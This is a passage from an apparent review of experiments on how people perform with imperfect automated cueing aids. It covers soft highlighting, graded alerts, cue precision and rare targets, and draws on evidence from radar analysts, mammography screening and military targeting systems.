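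In one experiment in the review, participants did several tasks with the help of software that was 73% accurate on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software, even though it was less accurate than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

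Newer data are less encouraging about weak aids. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, software that produces text or images, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same: people using the software showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone and software alone. But in these data, the software improved people's performance by a wide margin only when it was better at the task than they were.

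The 2026 comparison, which the review calls exploratory, uses only the small part of the data in which experimenters also tested the software alone (171 effects). Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. The review also excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, which were used in most of the experiments behind the 0.70 estimate. Both reviews found that results varied enormously between experiments, and that the accuracy of the software relative to its user predicted the outcome better than most other features they examined. Neither fitted a line to estimate the reliability below which an aid does harm, and nearly all their participants were working on a decision or a piece of writing rather than searching terrain.

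## Changing how a cue looks and what it says

A designer can change how an aid displays its cues without changing its accuracy or threshold. A cue can be a bright box or a faint tint, sit exactly on the target or slightly to one side, and come with or without a statement of how certain the software is. Each choice could affect how often operators miss uncued targets and how often they accept cues on the wrong object.

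### Shading in place of boxes

Soft highlighting replaces the box with a tint or shading that becomes stronger as the software's score for a region rises. A region that scores just below the threshold for a box therefore gets a moderate tint.

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reports seven online experiments. In the first four, people searched grids of handwritten digits for 2s while a simulated classifier darkened the digits likely to be 2s. One of these four compared graded darkening with all-or-nothing darkening, using weak classifiers (d′ from 0.75 to 1.25). The 41 participants found somewhat more 2s with graded darkening (*d* between 0.22 and 0.53).

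In the last three experiments, people searched satellite photographs for McDonald's restaurants. A neural network scored every part of each photograph. One display tinted the likely places red, and another drew a red box wherever the score passed 0.5, which typically gave six boxes. In the sixth experiment, 90 people could keep clicking until they found the restaurant or gave up, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong click. In the seventh, another 90 people either chose one place or answered that there was no restaurant, and then learned whether they were right.

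| | No highlighting | Boxes | Soft highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, repeated clicks | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, single answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Time spent on an empty photograph, repeated clicks | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |

The network scored about a quarter of the restaurants below 0.5, so they had no box. In the sixth experiment, people found more of these unboxed restaurants with soft highlighting than with boxes (*p* = .003) or with no highlighting (*p* = .018). Boxes elsewhere in the photograph did not measurably reduce the number they found.

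Many of the restaurants without a box still had a cue on the soft display, such as a visible tint on one that scored 0.4, so this result doesn't show that soft highlighting helps people find uncued targets. Soft highlighting can help people find a target that the software partly recognised, but not one that scores near zero, such as a bomb that the software was never trained to detect. A lower threshold would also have put a box on the restaurant that scored 0.4, and on more of the other buildings. Kneusel and Mozer tested only one threshold, so some of the advantage may come from marking more places rather than from grading the marks.

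The extra time on empty photographs matters because most real scenes are empty. Suppose an analyst views 1,000 photographs, 20 of which contain a target, and performs as people did in the sixth experiment. With soft highlighting, the analyst would find about 1.6 more targets than with boxes but spend about 28 more minutes looking at empty photographs. That may be worthwhile when the targets are missile launchers, but it wouldn't be for a drone operator who has to keep up with live video.

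The evidence on wrong cues is mixed. In the fifth experiment, where every photograph contained a restaurant, people clicked on an average of 3.6 wrong places with soft highlighting, 6.1 with boxes and 7.6 with neither. Soft highlighting apparently helped them decide which places to try first. The seventh experiment is a better test because a wrong answer was final. Kneusel and Mozer report that both kinds of highlighting led people to select more wrong places on empty photographs. However, their published hit rates and d′ values imply that this fell from about 22% of empty photographs without highlighting to 11% with boxes and 9% with soft highlighting. Either the report or the published values must be wrong. The difference between boxes and soft highlighting was not significant.

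### A soft glow at the checkpoint

The US Army's Soldier Center tested a softer cue in the checkpoint experiment described earlier, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*. The forty soldiers did 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching figure, 24 with a yellow glow and 24 with no cue. Unlike the highlighting in the satellite display, the glow did not vary with the software's confidence, so the experiment tested the look of soft highlighting but not the effect of showing confidence.

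Neither the box nor the glow helped soldiers look at the figure sooner or make fewer errors in telling friend from foe. Soldiers had little room to improve at finding him, because he could appear in only four places and they usually looked at him within a second. They let him come slightly closer before answering when he was marked with a box (25.0 metres) than when he had a glow (27.3 metres) or no cue (27.7 metres).

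Soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians who appeared in the windows, with no significant overall difference between the displays. The box therefore caused no measurable attentional tunnelling for the glow to reduce. One result counted against the glow, because soldiers using it reported 90% of the civilians who appeared at a preset time but only 81% of those who appeared while the soldier was looking at the figure. However, a civilian appeared on about 80% of trials, which gave soldiers good reason to keep checking the windows, so the test is weak evidence about rarer events.

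Soldiers also rated the glow more frustrating (45 on average) than the box (38.3) or no cue (36.2). Several complained of sore or tired eyes. The designers had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate a low-resolution headset, and it may have flickered as the figure moved. A smoother glow might be more comfortable, but a tint that works on a still photograph needs testing again on a moving person.

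Neither experiment found that people overlooked a faint cue more often than a bold one. In the satellite photographs, people found more of the high-scoring restaurants with a tint than with a box, and the soldiers looked at the glowing figure as quickly as at the boxed one. The drawbacks of the faint cues were longer searches of empty scenes and less comfortable viewing.

### Alerts graded by probability

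A likelihood alarm grades its alerts by how probable a target is, for example red for likely and amber for possible. In the earlier scene with 20 targets in 1,000 locations, suppose the aid gives a red cue to every location above the strict threshold and an amber cue to every location between the strict and middle thresholds.

| | Targets | Non-targets | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
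| Red | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Amber | 6 | 88 | 6% |
| No cue | 2 | 882 | 0.2% |

An ungraded aid at the middle threshold would put identical boxes on all 116 cued locations. A gunner with time to inspect only 22 of them would find three or four targets by choosing at random, but 12 by choosing a graded aid's red cues.

Grading the cues still leaves two targets unmarked, however, and makes the six amber ones look less urgent than they did with plain boxes. An operator who learns to ignore amber will miss those six, even in quiet periods when there is time to check everything. Grading therefore helps a busy operator most, and it can reduce misses among the red targets while increasing them among the amber ones.

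People don't always benefit from graded information. In the traffic experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, pilots using the lower threshold responded more slowly when the alert had an intermediate level. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when the aid showed a number for the strength of its evidence. Schuler lists three studies in which being told how likely an aid was to be right helped operators and three in which operators used that information poorly.

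The form of the information may explain part of the disagreement. A tint or a red cue helps people choose where to look first, which takes no arithmetic. A number beside a single image is useful only if people combine it with their own impression, which they tend to do badly.

### A threat estimate above the box

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, used the checkpoint scenario again, with a cue that estimated whether the figure was hostile. They analysed results from 29 soldiers. In one block of trials, the figure had a plain box. In another, a bar above the box filled up as the estimate moved from "friendly" to "enemy", and in the third, a row of ten dots filled up in the same way. The estimate changed ten times a second and wavered visibly when it was uncertain. It became steadier and more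 accurate as the figure approached. A running score encouraged soldiers to decide quickly. They took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in the 2022 experiment.

The researchers predicted that the estimates would improve accuracy, but they found little evidence of any overall effect. Results differed between the displays only for figures in unmixed camouflage, whose side was clear to anyone who could see the pattern well. The table gives the estimated share of each type of answer that was wrong.

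| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m, box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m, bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m, dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m, box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m, bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m, dots | 33% | 37% |

With the plain box, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy", and were right more often when they did. With a bar or dots, they were no longer cautious about figures that started farther away. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted and relied on the estimate more when they couldn't see the figure well.

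If that is right, the extra reliance did harm. The share of "enemy" answers that were wrong roughly doubled, while "friendly" answers became hardly more accurate. When soldiers can't see a target well, relying on an aid makes sense only if the aid can identify the target better than they can. Here the estimate was least accurate early in the trial, when soldiers were making their decisions. A real aid could easily have the same weakness, because both the software and the soldier get less detail from a distant figure.

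The evidence for greater reliance is weak, though. The experimenters inferred it from the pattern of errors, and they report no direct test of whether the displays differed. The 95% interval for wrong "enemy" answers at the longer distance ran from 6% to 34% with the plain box and from 20% to 47% with the dots, so the two overlap. (The interval printed for the bar, 1% to 22%, doesn't contain its own estimate of 39% and is presumably a misprint.)

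The display also let soldiers recognise a false box by its missing estimate, which no real aid would allow. The software drew false boxes around some civilians, but it showed the bar and dots only above the real target.

### Telling operators how often the aid is right

A bar above a figure describes one case, but operators can also be told how often the aid is right in general, and which statistic they receive makes a difference. Schuler reanalysed a 2020 experiment by Du and colleagues in which 60 students flew the simulated drone mission described earlier, once with a 74% reliable aid and once with a 90% reliable aid. One group received the aid's reliability, another its hit rate and correct-rejection rate, and a third its PPV and NPV. The table shows the last 25 trials with the 74% aid, whose alerts were right 54% of the time and whose silences were right 92% of the time.

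| | Reliability | Hit and correct-rejection rates | PPV and NPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed unchecked | 30% | 31% | 17% |
| Alerts ignored unchecked | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| Silences trusted unchecked | 49% | 36% | 85% |
| Correct decisions during silence | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Total score | 265 | 256 | 278 |

The information students had about the aid mainly affected what they did when it gave no alert. Those who knew the NPV mostly stopped checking in these cases, and the time they saved improved their score on the joystick task. Those who knew the correct-rejection rate checked the most, perhaps because some mistook that rate, which was only 69%, for the chance that the aid was right when it gave no alert. The groups did not differ significantly in how they handled alerts.

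Knowing the NPV therefore made people less likely to look for threats the aid had missed. The scoring rewarded this, as it rewarded ignoring poor alerts in Schuler's own experiment. But an operator searching for something far more dangerous might need to keep checking.

In a second experiment, Schuler gave some students the aid's predictive values, as either percentages or frequencies, and gave others no figures. The students who received the values adjusted their behaviour slightly faster, but the others learned from the feedback after each trial and eventually performed about as well. Soldiers rarely get such prompt feedback, so the values could help them more, provided that someone has measured those values where the soldiers are operating.

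### Cues that miss by a few degrees

A cue can identify the right target and still appear in the wrong place, for example if a headset has slipped. Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*. In a simulated infrared view, 29 soldiers searched an arc of standing people for the one holding a rifle. They turned the sensor with hand grips, could zoom in, and had 60 seconds per scene. The cue was either absent, exactly above the armed person, or off by 1, 3 or 5 degrees. The people stood between half a metre and 20 metres apart, at three ranges that were about 150, 500 and 1,000 metres, judging by the number of people in view.

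| Error of the cue | Time saved at about 150 m | Time saved at about 500 m | Time saved at about 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 s | 14.0 s | 21.2 s |
| 1° | 4.3 s | 13.4 s | 18.1 s |
| 3° | 3.9 s | 11.9 s | 13.4 s |
| 5° | 4.2 s | 10.6 s | 12.9 s |

Every cue saved time compared with an unaided search, even one that was 5 degrees off. The cue that was 5 degrees off saved nearly as much time as a perfect one at the shortest range, but only about 60% as much at the longest.

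Geometry explains most of this. At 1,000 metres, an error of 1 degree puts the cue about 17 metres to one side of the armed person. That is off by about one person if people stand 20 metres apart, but by about 35 people if they stand half a metre apart. At 150 metres, the same error puts the cue less than three metres off, or about five people in the densest crowd.

Precision therefore mattered more in crowded scenes. At the longest range, a perfect cue saved 14.3 seconds more in the densest scenes than in the sparsest, and a cue with a 1-degree error saved 9.4 seconds more. With errors of 3 and 5 degrees, the extra saving was under five seconds and not significant.

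The displaced cues rarely led soldiers to choose the wrong person. Of the 127 failures, 105 happened because time ran out. In the toy-block search, by contrast, students usually accepted a lookalike when an arrow marked it. In the soldiers' task, the rifle distinguished the target from everyone else, the target was always near the cue, and soldiers knew that the cue might be off. They apparently treated it as a place to start looking.

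However, the scoring may have hidden some mistakes. Graybeal and colleagues accepted any answer within 1.35 degrees of the armed person, so a soldier who chose the unarmed person directly under a cue that was 1 degree off would have scored as correct. That can't have happened with the larger cue errors.

More precise cues thus make search faster, especially at long range and in crowds. It isn't known whether precision affects the detection of uncued targets, because every scene contained only one armed person. An imprecise cue makes an operator look at more people, but only around the cue, so it would do little to help find a second gunman on the other side of the scene.

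### Confidence in unfamiliar scenes

Tints, graded alerts and threat estimates all depend on the software's scores, and scores that are informative in testing could become misleading in the field. In one of Kneusel and Mozer's digit experiments, random shading seemed to make people do worse than no shading.

A change in the base rate can make the percentages an aid displays wrong. Suppose a developer calibrates an aid on images in which half the locations contain a target, so that 90% of the locations scored at 90% are real targets. If only 2% of locations contain targets in the field, that share falls to about 16%, for the same reason that a cue's PPV falls when targets are rare. A display that still showed 90% would badly mislead an operator deciding whether to fire. The order of the scores would not change, so a tint would still direct the operator to the best candidates first. The developer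 could also correct the percentages if a reasonable estimate of the new base rate were available.

A change in the scene's contents is harder to correct, because it can also change the order of the scores. Gardony and colleagues cite research showing that current classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that their training images don't cover. A new type of vehicle might score close to zero, or an unfamiliar piece of farm machinery might score higher than a tank. The satellite experiments don't test this, because the photographs came from the same source as the network's training images, and Kneusel and Mozer had removed restaurants that didn't follow the classic design.

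An operator who has learned to read a missing tint as "almost certainly nothing" would have little reason to inspect the new vehicle. Gardony and colleagues describe software that estimates how much of its uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and either withholds its label or displays that uncertainty. A separate mark for unfamiliar objects would distinguish them from empty ground, which a low target score can't do. It would help only if the software could recognise that an object was unfamiliar, and each mark would give the operator one more thing to check.

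## Sensor imagery, rare targets and professional operators

Most volunteers in the experiments described so far were students, and about half the cases they judged contained a target or a fault. They often learned at once whether they had been right, and a mistake usually lost them a few points. By contrast, an officer who approves attacks from sensor images has been trained on those images, may go for hours without seeing a target, may have less than a minute for each decision, and can get the wrong people killed. Some systems show the officer only the software's conclusion, with no image to check.

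These differences could make an aid more or less useful than it was in the laboratory. Training, for example, leaves less room for an aid to improve detection, but it may help people spot the aid's mistakes. Studies of radar analysts and radiologists reproduce some of these conditions, but none reproduces all of them.

### A missile launcher in every radar image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed picture from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. It works from far away and in any weather, but vehicles are hard to recognise because each shows up as a few bright spots.

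The launcher experiment by See and colleagues used such images. The twelve observers were volunteers at a US Air Force base. None had worked with radar operationally, although nine had taken part in earlier experiments with similar pictures. Each observer had to click on the launcher, which was present on every trial, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

Overall, observers picked the right spot in 79% of images both with and without boxes, and took about 5.5 seconds either way. Their confidence was significantly higher with boxes, at 4.4 compared with 4.1. The next table divides the aided images by what the boxes marked. The last two columns cover only the most cluttered of the three sites, where young pines and bushes stood among the vehicles.

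| Boxes | Correct, all sites | Time, all sites | Correct, cluttered site | Confidence, cluttered site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaided) | 79% | 5.5 s | 63% | 3.1 |
| Four on background, none on a vehicle | 71% | 8.3 s | 51% | 2.5 |
| Launcher and similar lorry, two on background | 80% | 5.0 s | 53% | 4.3 |
| Launcher, lorry and van, one on background | 88% | 4.2 s | 82% | 4.6 |

See and colleagues may be right to conclude that an aid whose boxes are all false is worse than no aid, but their comparison doesn't establish it. The unaided row averages all the images, including those on which the software did well. The software probably failed on images where the launcher gave a weak echo, which people would find harder even without boxes. The aided rows could therefore look as they do even if the boxes had no effect.

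The results on open ground support this doubt. Observers found the launcher in 100% of the images where no vehicle had a box and in only 86% of those where all three did. It is hard to see how false boxes could have helped. The images came from 98 distinct scenes, some shown repeatedly, so a few easy or difficult scenes could have produced large differences between the rows. Unaided accuracy on the matching images would have shown whether they did, but See and colleagues report only the overall average.

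The confidence ratings are more worrying, because they would have misled a commander who relied on them when deciding whether to approve an attack. At the cluttered site, when both the launcher and the lorry had a box, observers were right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two vehicles. Without boxes, they were right 63% of the time but were much less confident.

The experiment can't measure how often people report a launcher that isn't there, because every image contained one. All the errors were clicks in the wrong place.

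Earlier radar studies reviewed by See and colleagues suggest that the number of false cues in an image matters a great deal. In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and colleagues, operators correctly designated 67% of targets without cues. With cues, they designated 93% when there were no false cues, 90% when each image had one, and 67% when each had three. Fulkerson (1980) always cued the true target and added one, four or eight false cues. Operators did significantly better than they did without the aid only when there was one false cue. In the launcher experiment, at least three boxes per image did not mark the launcher, so the lack of an average benefit is consistent with both results.

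Lookalike vehicles seem to matter less when they aren't marked with boxes, although the evidence is thin. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (1998), See, Schneider and Kuperman gave ten operators 1,560 simulated images containing up to four cargo lorries and sometimes a launcher. The lorries had no effect on hits or false alarms, though two or three of them slowed the operators down. The lorry's radar echo may have been too unlike the launcher's to confuse anyone.

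### Radar analysts by profession

Training changes how people look at sensor images. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues recorded eye movements during a radar search task and found that professional analysts searched very differently from novices. Professionals may well use cues differently too.

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested twelve expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 vehicles, some of them targets, and the analysts marked the ones they considered targets. Red boxes surrounded some vehicles, and 80%, 50% or 33% of the boxes were correct, depending on the block. The experimenters told the analysts the percentage for each block. This percentage, which the paper calls reliability, is the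 PPV. For comparison, the analysts also judged mirror images of the same scenes without boxes.

| Share of boxes that were correct | Targets marked, with boxes | Targets marked, without | Other vehicles marked, with boxes | Other vehicles marked, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 23% | 24% |
| 33% | 52% | 66% | 21% | 26% |

With the best aid, analysts found about 13 more of every 100 targets but also wrongly marked about 10 more of every 100 other vehicles. With the worst aid, they marked fewer of both. Neither aid significantly changed their ability to tell targets from other vehicles (d′), so the aids mainly changed how readily analysts called something a target.

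Setter and colleagues consider that readiness useful if future aids attach a confidence level to each box. The trade-off looks less attractive for someone choosing what to strike. If other vehicles outnumbered targets by ten to one and analysts shifted by the same amount, the 13 extra targets would come with nearly 100 extra mistakes.

The paper doesn't give the share of vehicles that were targets. If it was about half, a box from the aid that was right 50% of the time contained no information, and a box from the aid that was right 33% of the time was evidence that the vehicle was *not* a target. The 33% aid may therefore have differed from aids in the field, where even a box from an aid with a low PPV usually makes a target more likely.

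The US Air Force sponsored a larger study by the same group, *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008). The researchers recruited 25 people with a background in radar interpretation, some still serving and some now students in the reserves. Despite this background, five knew so little about radar targets that the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

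The other 20 searched 72 images for a tank and two types of armoured vehicle among lorries and bulldozers. Red ellipses from a simulated aid marked 80% of the targets, and 80% of the ellipses were correct. The analysts marked 78% to 80% of the targets and 26% or 27% of the other vehicles, which was close to the aid's own rates. They weren't copying the aid, because they marked only 84% of the targets that had an ellipse and about 40% of the other vehicles that had one. But their independent judgement seems to have made them little more accurate than copying would have, much as in the experiments with coloured dots.

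These figures imply that the analysts found about 59% of the targets without an ellipse, 25 points below their rate for targets with one. The study had no unaided condition, so it can't show whether the ellipses drew attention away from the unmarked vehicles. Without an aid, analysts in the 2007 experiment found 58% to 69% of targets. This rough comparison suggests that the ellipses helped analysts find the marked targets and did little to hinder their search for the rest.

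Nine analysts repeated a shorter version while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked longer at vehicles marked with an ellipse. They had been told to examine every vehicle and had no time limit, but they never looked at about 6% of the vehicles and examined some others twice. The researchers suggest letting analysts use a second colour to mark vehicles they have already rejected.

### When targets are rare

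All these images contained targets, whereas most real surveillance images don't. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

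This effect can arise because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they answer "target". Demanding stronger evidence is partly sensible, since the best β rises as targets become rarer, but it is a poor habit when a miss is far worse than a needless second look.

Professionals aren't immune. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half contained cancer, and missed 12%. (They also knew that no patient depended on that session, so prevalence may not account for the whole difference.)

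An experiment in which half the scenes contain a target will tend to overstate how many uncued targets an operator finds in the field. The aviators in De Maio and Becker's study had a detection rate of over 98%, but they were looking for stationary vehicles in high-contrast infrared images. Some scans showed empty terrain, but three quarters contained between 6 and 14 vehicles.

A cue changes the target prevalence an operator encounters. In the scene used earlier, with 20 targets in 1,000 locations, 15.5% of the marked locations contain a target, compared with 0.2% of the unmarked ones, or about 1 in 440. An operator who examines only the marked locations finds targets fairly often and should stay alert there, while one who also searches the unmarked locations will rarely find a target in them. If the prevalence effect works separately on the two groups, the aid will reduce misses at marked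 locations and increase them at unmarked ones.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) combined rare targets with cues in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, using volunteers with no medical training. Correct marks helped the volunteers find the rare cancers, but when the aid failed to mark a cancer, they were more likely to miss it than people who had no aid. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, though volunteers who can hardly read a mammogram have more reason than a radiologist to rely on the marks.

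### Mammography and the first cueing software

Breast screening provides the best data on professionals working with a cueing aid. The mammogram readers are specialists, only about 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds, and missed cancers and false alarms both cause harm. Researchers can also count many of the misses, because an overlooked cancer often causes symptoms before the next screening. Doctors call a cancer that appears between screenings an interval cancer. Armies seldom have comparable records of the targets they overlooked.

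Around the turn of the century, American hospitals began using computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women called back rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies increased by about a fifth. The share of cancers found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this change was not statistically significant.

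*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered more than 600,000 mammograms from a later period, when radiologists had had more time to get used to the marks. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and they wrongly called back about the same share of healthy women either way. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways found a significantly smaller share of cancers with the software.

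Unmarked cancers may explain some of that loss. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 60 cases, half of them with cancer, to 20 readers who used the software and 19 who did not. The group with the software found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had not correctly marked. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers for which the software's output was wrong, so the size of the overall loss can't be applied to a clinic, but the readers were qualified and doing a version of their own job.

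### Newer software in breast screening

Recent results are much better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with newer AI software. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers.

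| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women called back | 772 (14.6 per 1,000) | 765 (14.5 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false positives, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial also showed that AI support did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), which is a harder test, but the drop from 93 to 82 could easily be chance. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers and was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some of those were still worth finding early, and others may never have done harm.

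*Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 463,000 women in Germany. With the AI software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study was not randomised, and the researchers adjusted statistically for differences between the groups.

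Unlike every target cueing aid in this literature, the German software let the radiologist decide first and raised an alert only if the radiologist had called a highly suspicious mammogram normal. Its roughly 4,000 alerts led to about 200 cancer diagnoses. An alert that comes after the decision can't stop a person from searching, although someone who expects one may search less carefully.

More accurate software may not explain all of the improvement between 2007 and 2025, because other things changed too. The American studies compared radiologists reading alone with and without the software's marks. The Swedish trial compared two whole screening procedures, and part of the gain may come from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers who knew these were the most likely to show cancer. If so, the software partly offset the prevalence effect. The American radiologists also called back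 about a tenth of healthy women, far more than the Swedish radiologists did. Fenton's before-and-after comparison was also more open to other influences than a randomised trial.

Radiologists gained little or nothing from one mammography aid and a good deal from another. A single figure for "AI in mammography" would have misled a hospital when either aid was in use, and a single figure for military aids could mislead in the same way.

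### Approving what the machine recommends

Some military aids recommend an action, such as which unit should attack which target, instead of marking a place. A gunner can see that a box surrounds a rock, but a commander has to repeat the comparison that the aid was supposed to spare them to tell that a recommended attack is wrong.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared the two kinds of help in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them. One version of the aid only organised the information. Three others recommended choices, and the advice was right either 60% or 80% of the time. People decided faster when the advice was right. When the 80% aid was wrong, they made less accurate decisions with recommendations than with organised information. When the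 60% aid was wrong, both kinds of help harmed their decisions.

Experience partly protects people from bad recommendations. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms were, and showed them a rating that supposedly came from AI software. When that rating was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both gave the correct answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%, even though they could see the full image.

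*Leading the Convoy* compared how students and members of special operations forces chose a route for a convoy after receiving conflicting advice from a human and an automated tool. The 126 students had an average age of 19, and the 29 special operations members had an average age of 38, so any difference in reliance could come from age as easily as from military training.

Time pressure deserves more study. According to See and colleagues, Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) gave people between two and eight seconds to identify ships in infrared images, and the time limit did not affect their accuracy. An aid that was right 70% or 90% of the time improved their accuracy. But they had only one image and one question to deal with, and the drone and gunnery experiments suggest that the danger comes from having other work to do at the same time.

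### Accuracy figures for systems in use

Published figures for military systems in service are scarce and come mostly from journalists. The Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) describes Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding objects in surveillance images. It reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while the software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. A targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it.

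Maven's 60% seems to be the share of tanks that the software recognised, whereas reliability also depends on correct silences and false alarms. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the estimate that aids start to help at a reliability of about 0.70, and it doesn't show that Maven did harm. Suppose 2% of the objects the software examines are tanks and it recognises 60% of them. Its reliability would be 98% if it wrongly labelled 1% of the other objects as tanks, but 50% if it wrongly labelled half of them.

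The article gave no details of the images, the number of cases or the rule for scoring an answer, and Maven's software has changed since. The soldiers' 84% also does not measure how well soldiers do with Maven, the comparison needed for a break-even point. Software that recognises fewer tanks than a soldier may still be useful if it searches thousands of images that no soldier would have time to open.

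Abraham (2024), writing in +972 Magazine, reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Anonymous intelligence officers said that a check of several hundred people it had flagged found it was right about 90% of the time. This figure is a PPV, so it doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. The officers also said that Lavender had flagged up to 37,000 people. At that total, a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

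According to the same officers, the person approving a strike often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. If that account is accurate, almost none of the laboratory findings apply directly, because the studies behind the break-even estimate included only people who could see the raw information. An approver who never looks at that information can't catch the aid's errors, so the decision is about as accurate as the software.

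Some of the military trials in the open literature measure operators' opinions. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) describes demonstration flights in which crews of US surveillance aircraft used target recognition software to look for missile launchers. Four operators filled in a questionnaire. They rated the cue boxes 4.75 out of 5 for their effect on situational awareness. Three wanted the software built into their main display, and three wanted it to show a confidence level for each identification. The study did not measure how many launchers the operators found with or without the boxes. The radar observers' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same, which is a reason not to treat such ratings as a substitute for measuring detection.
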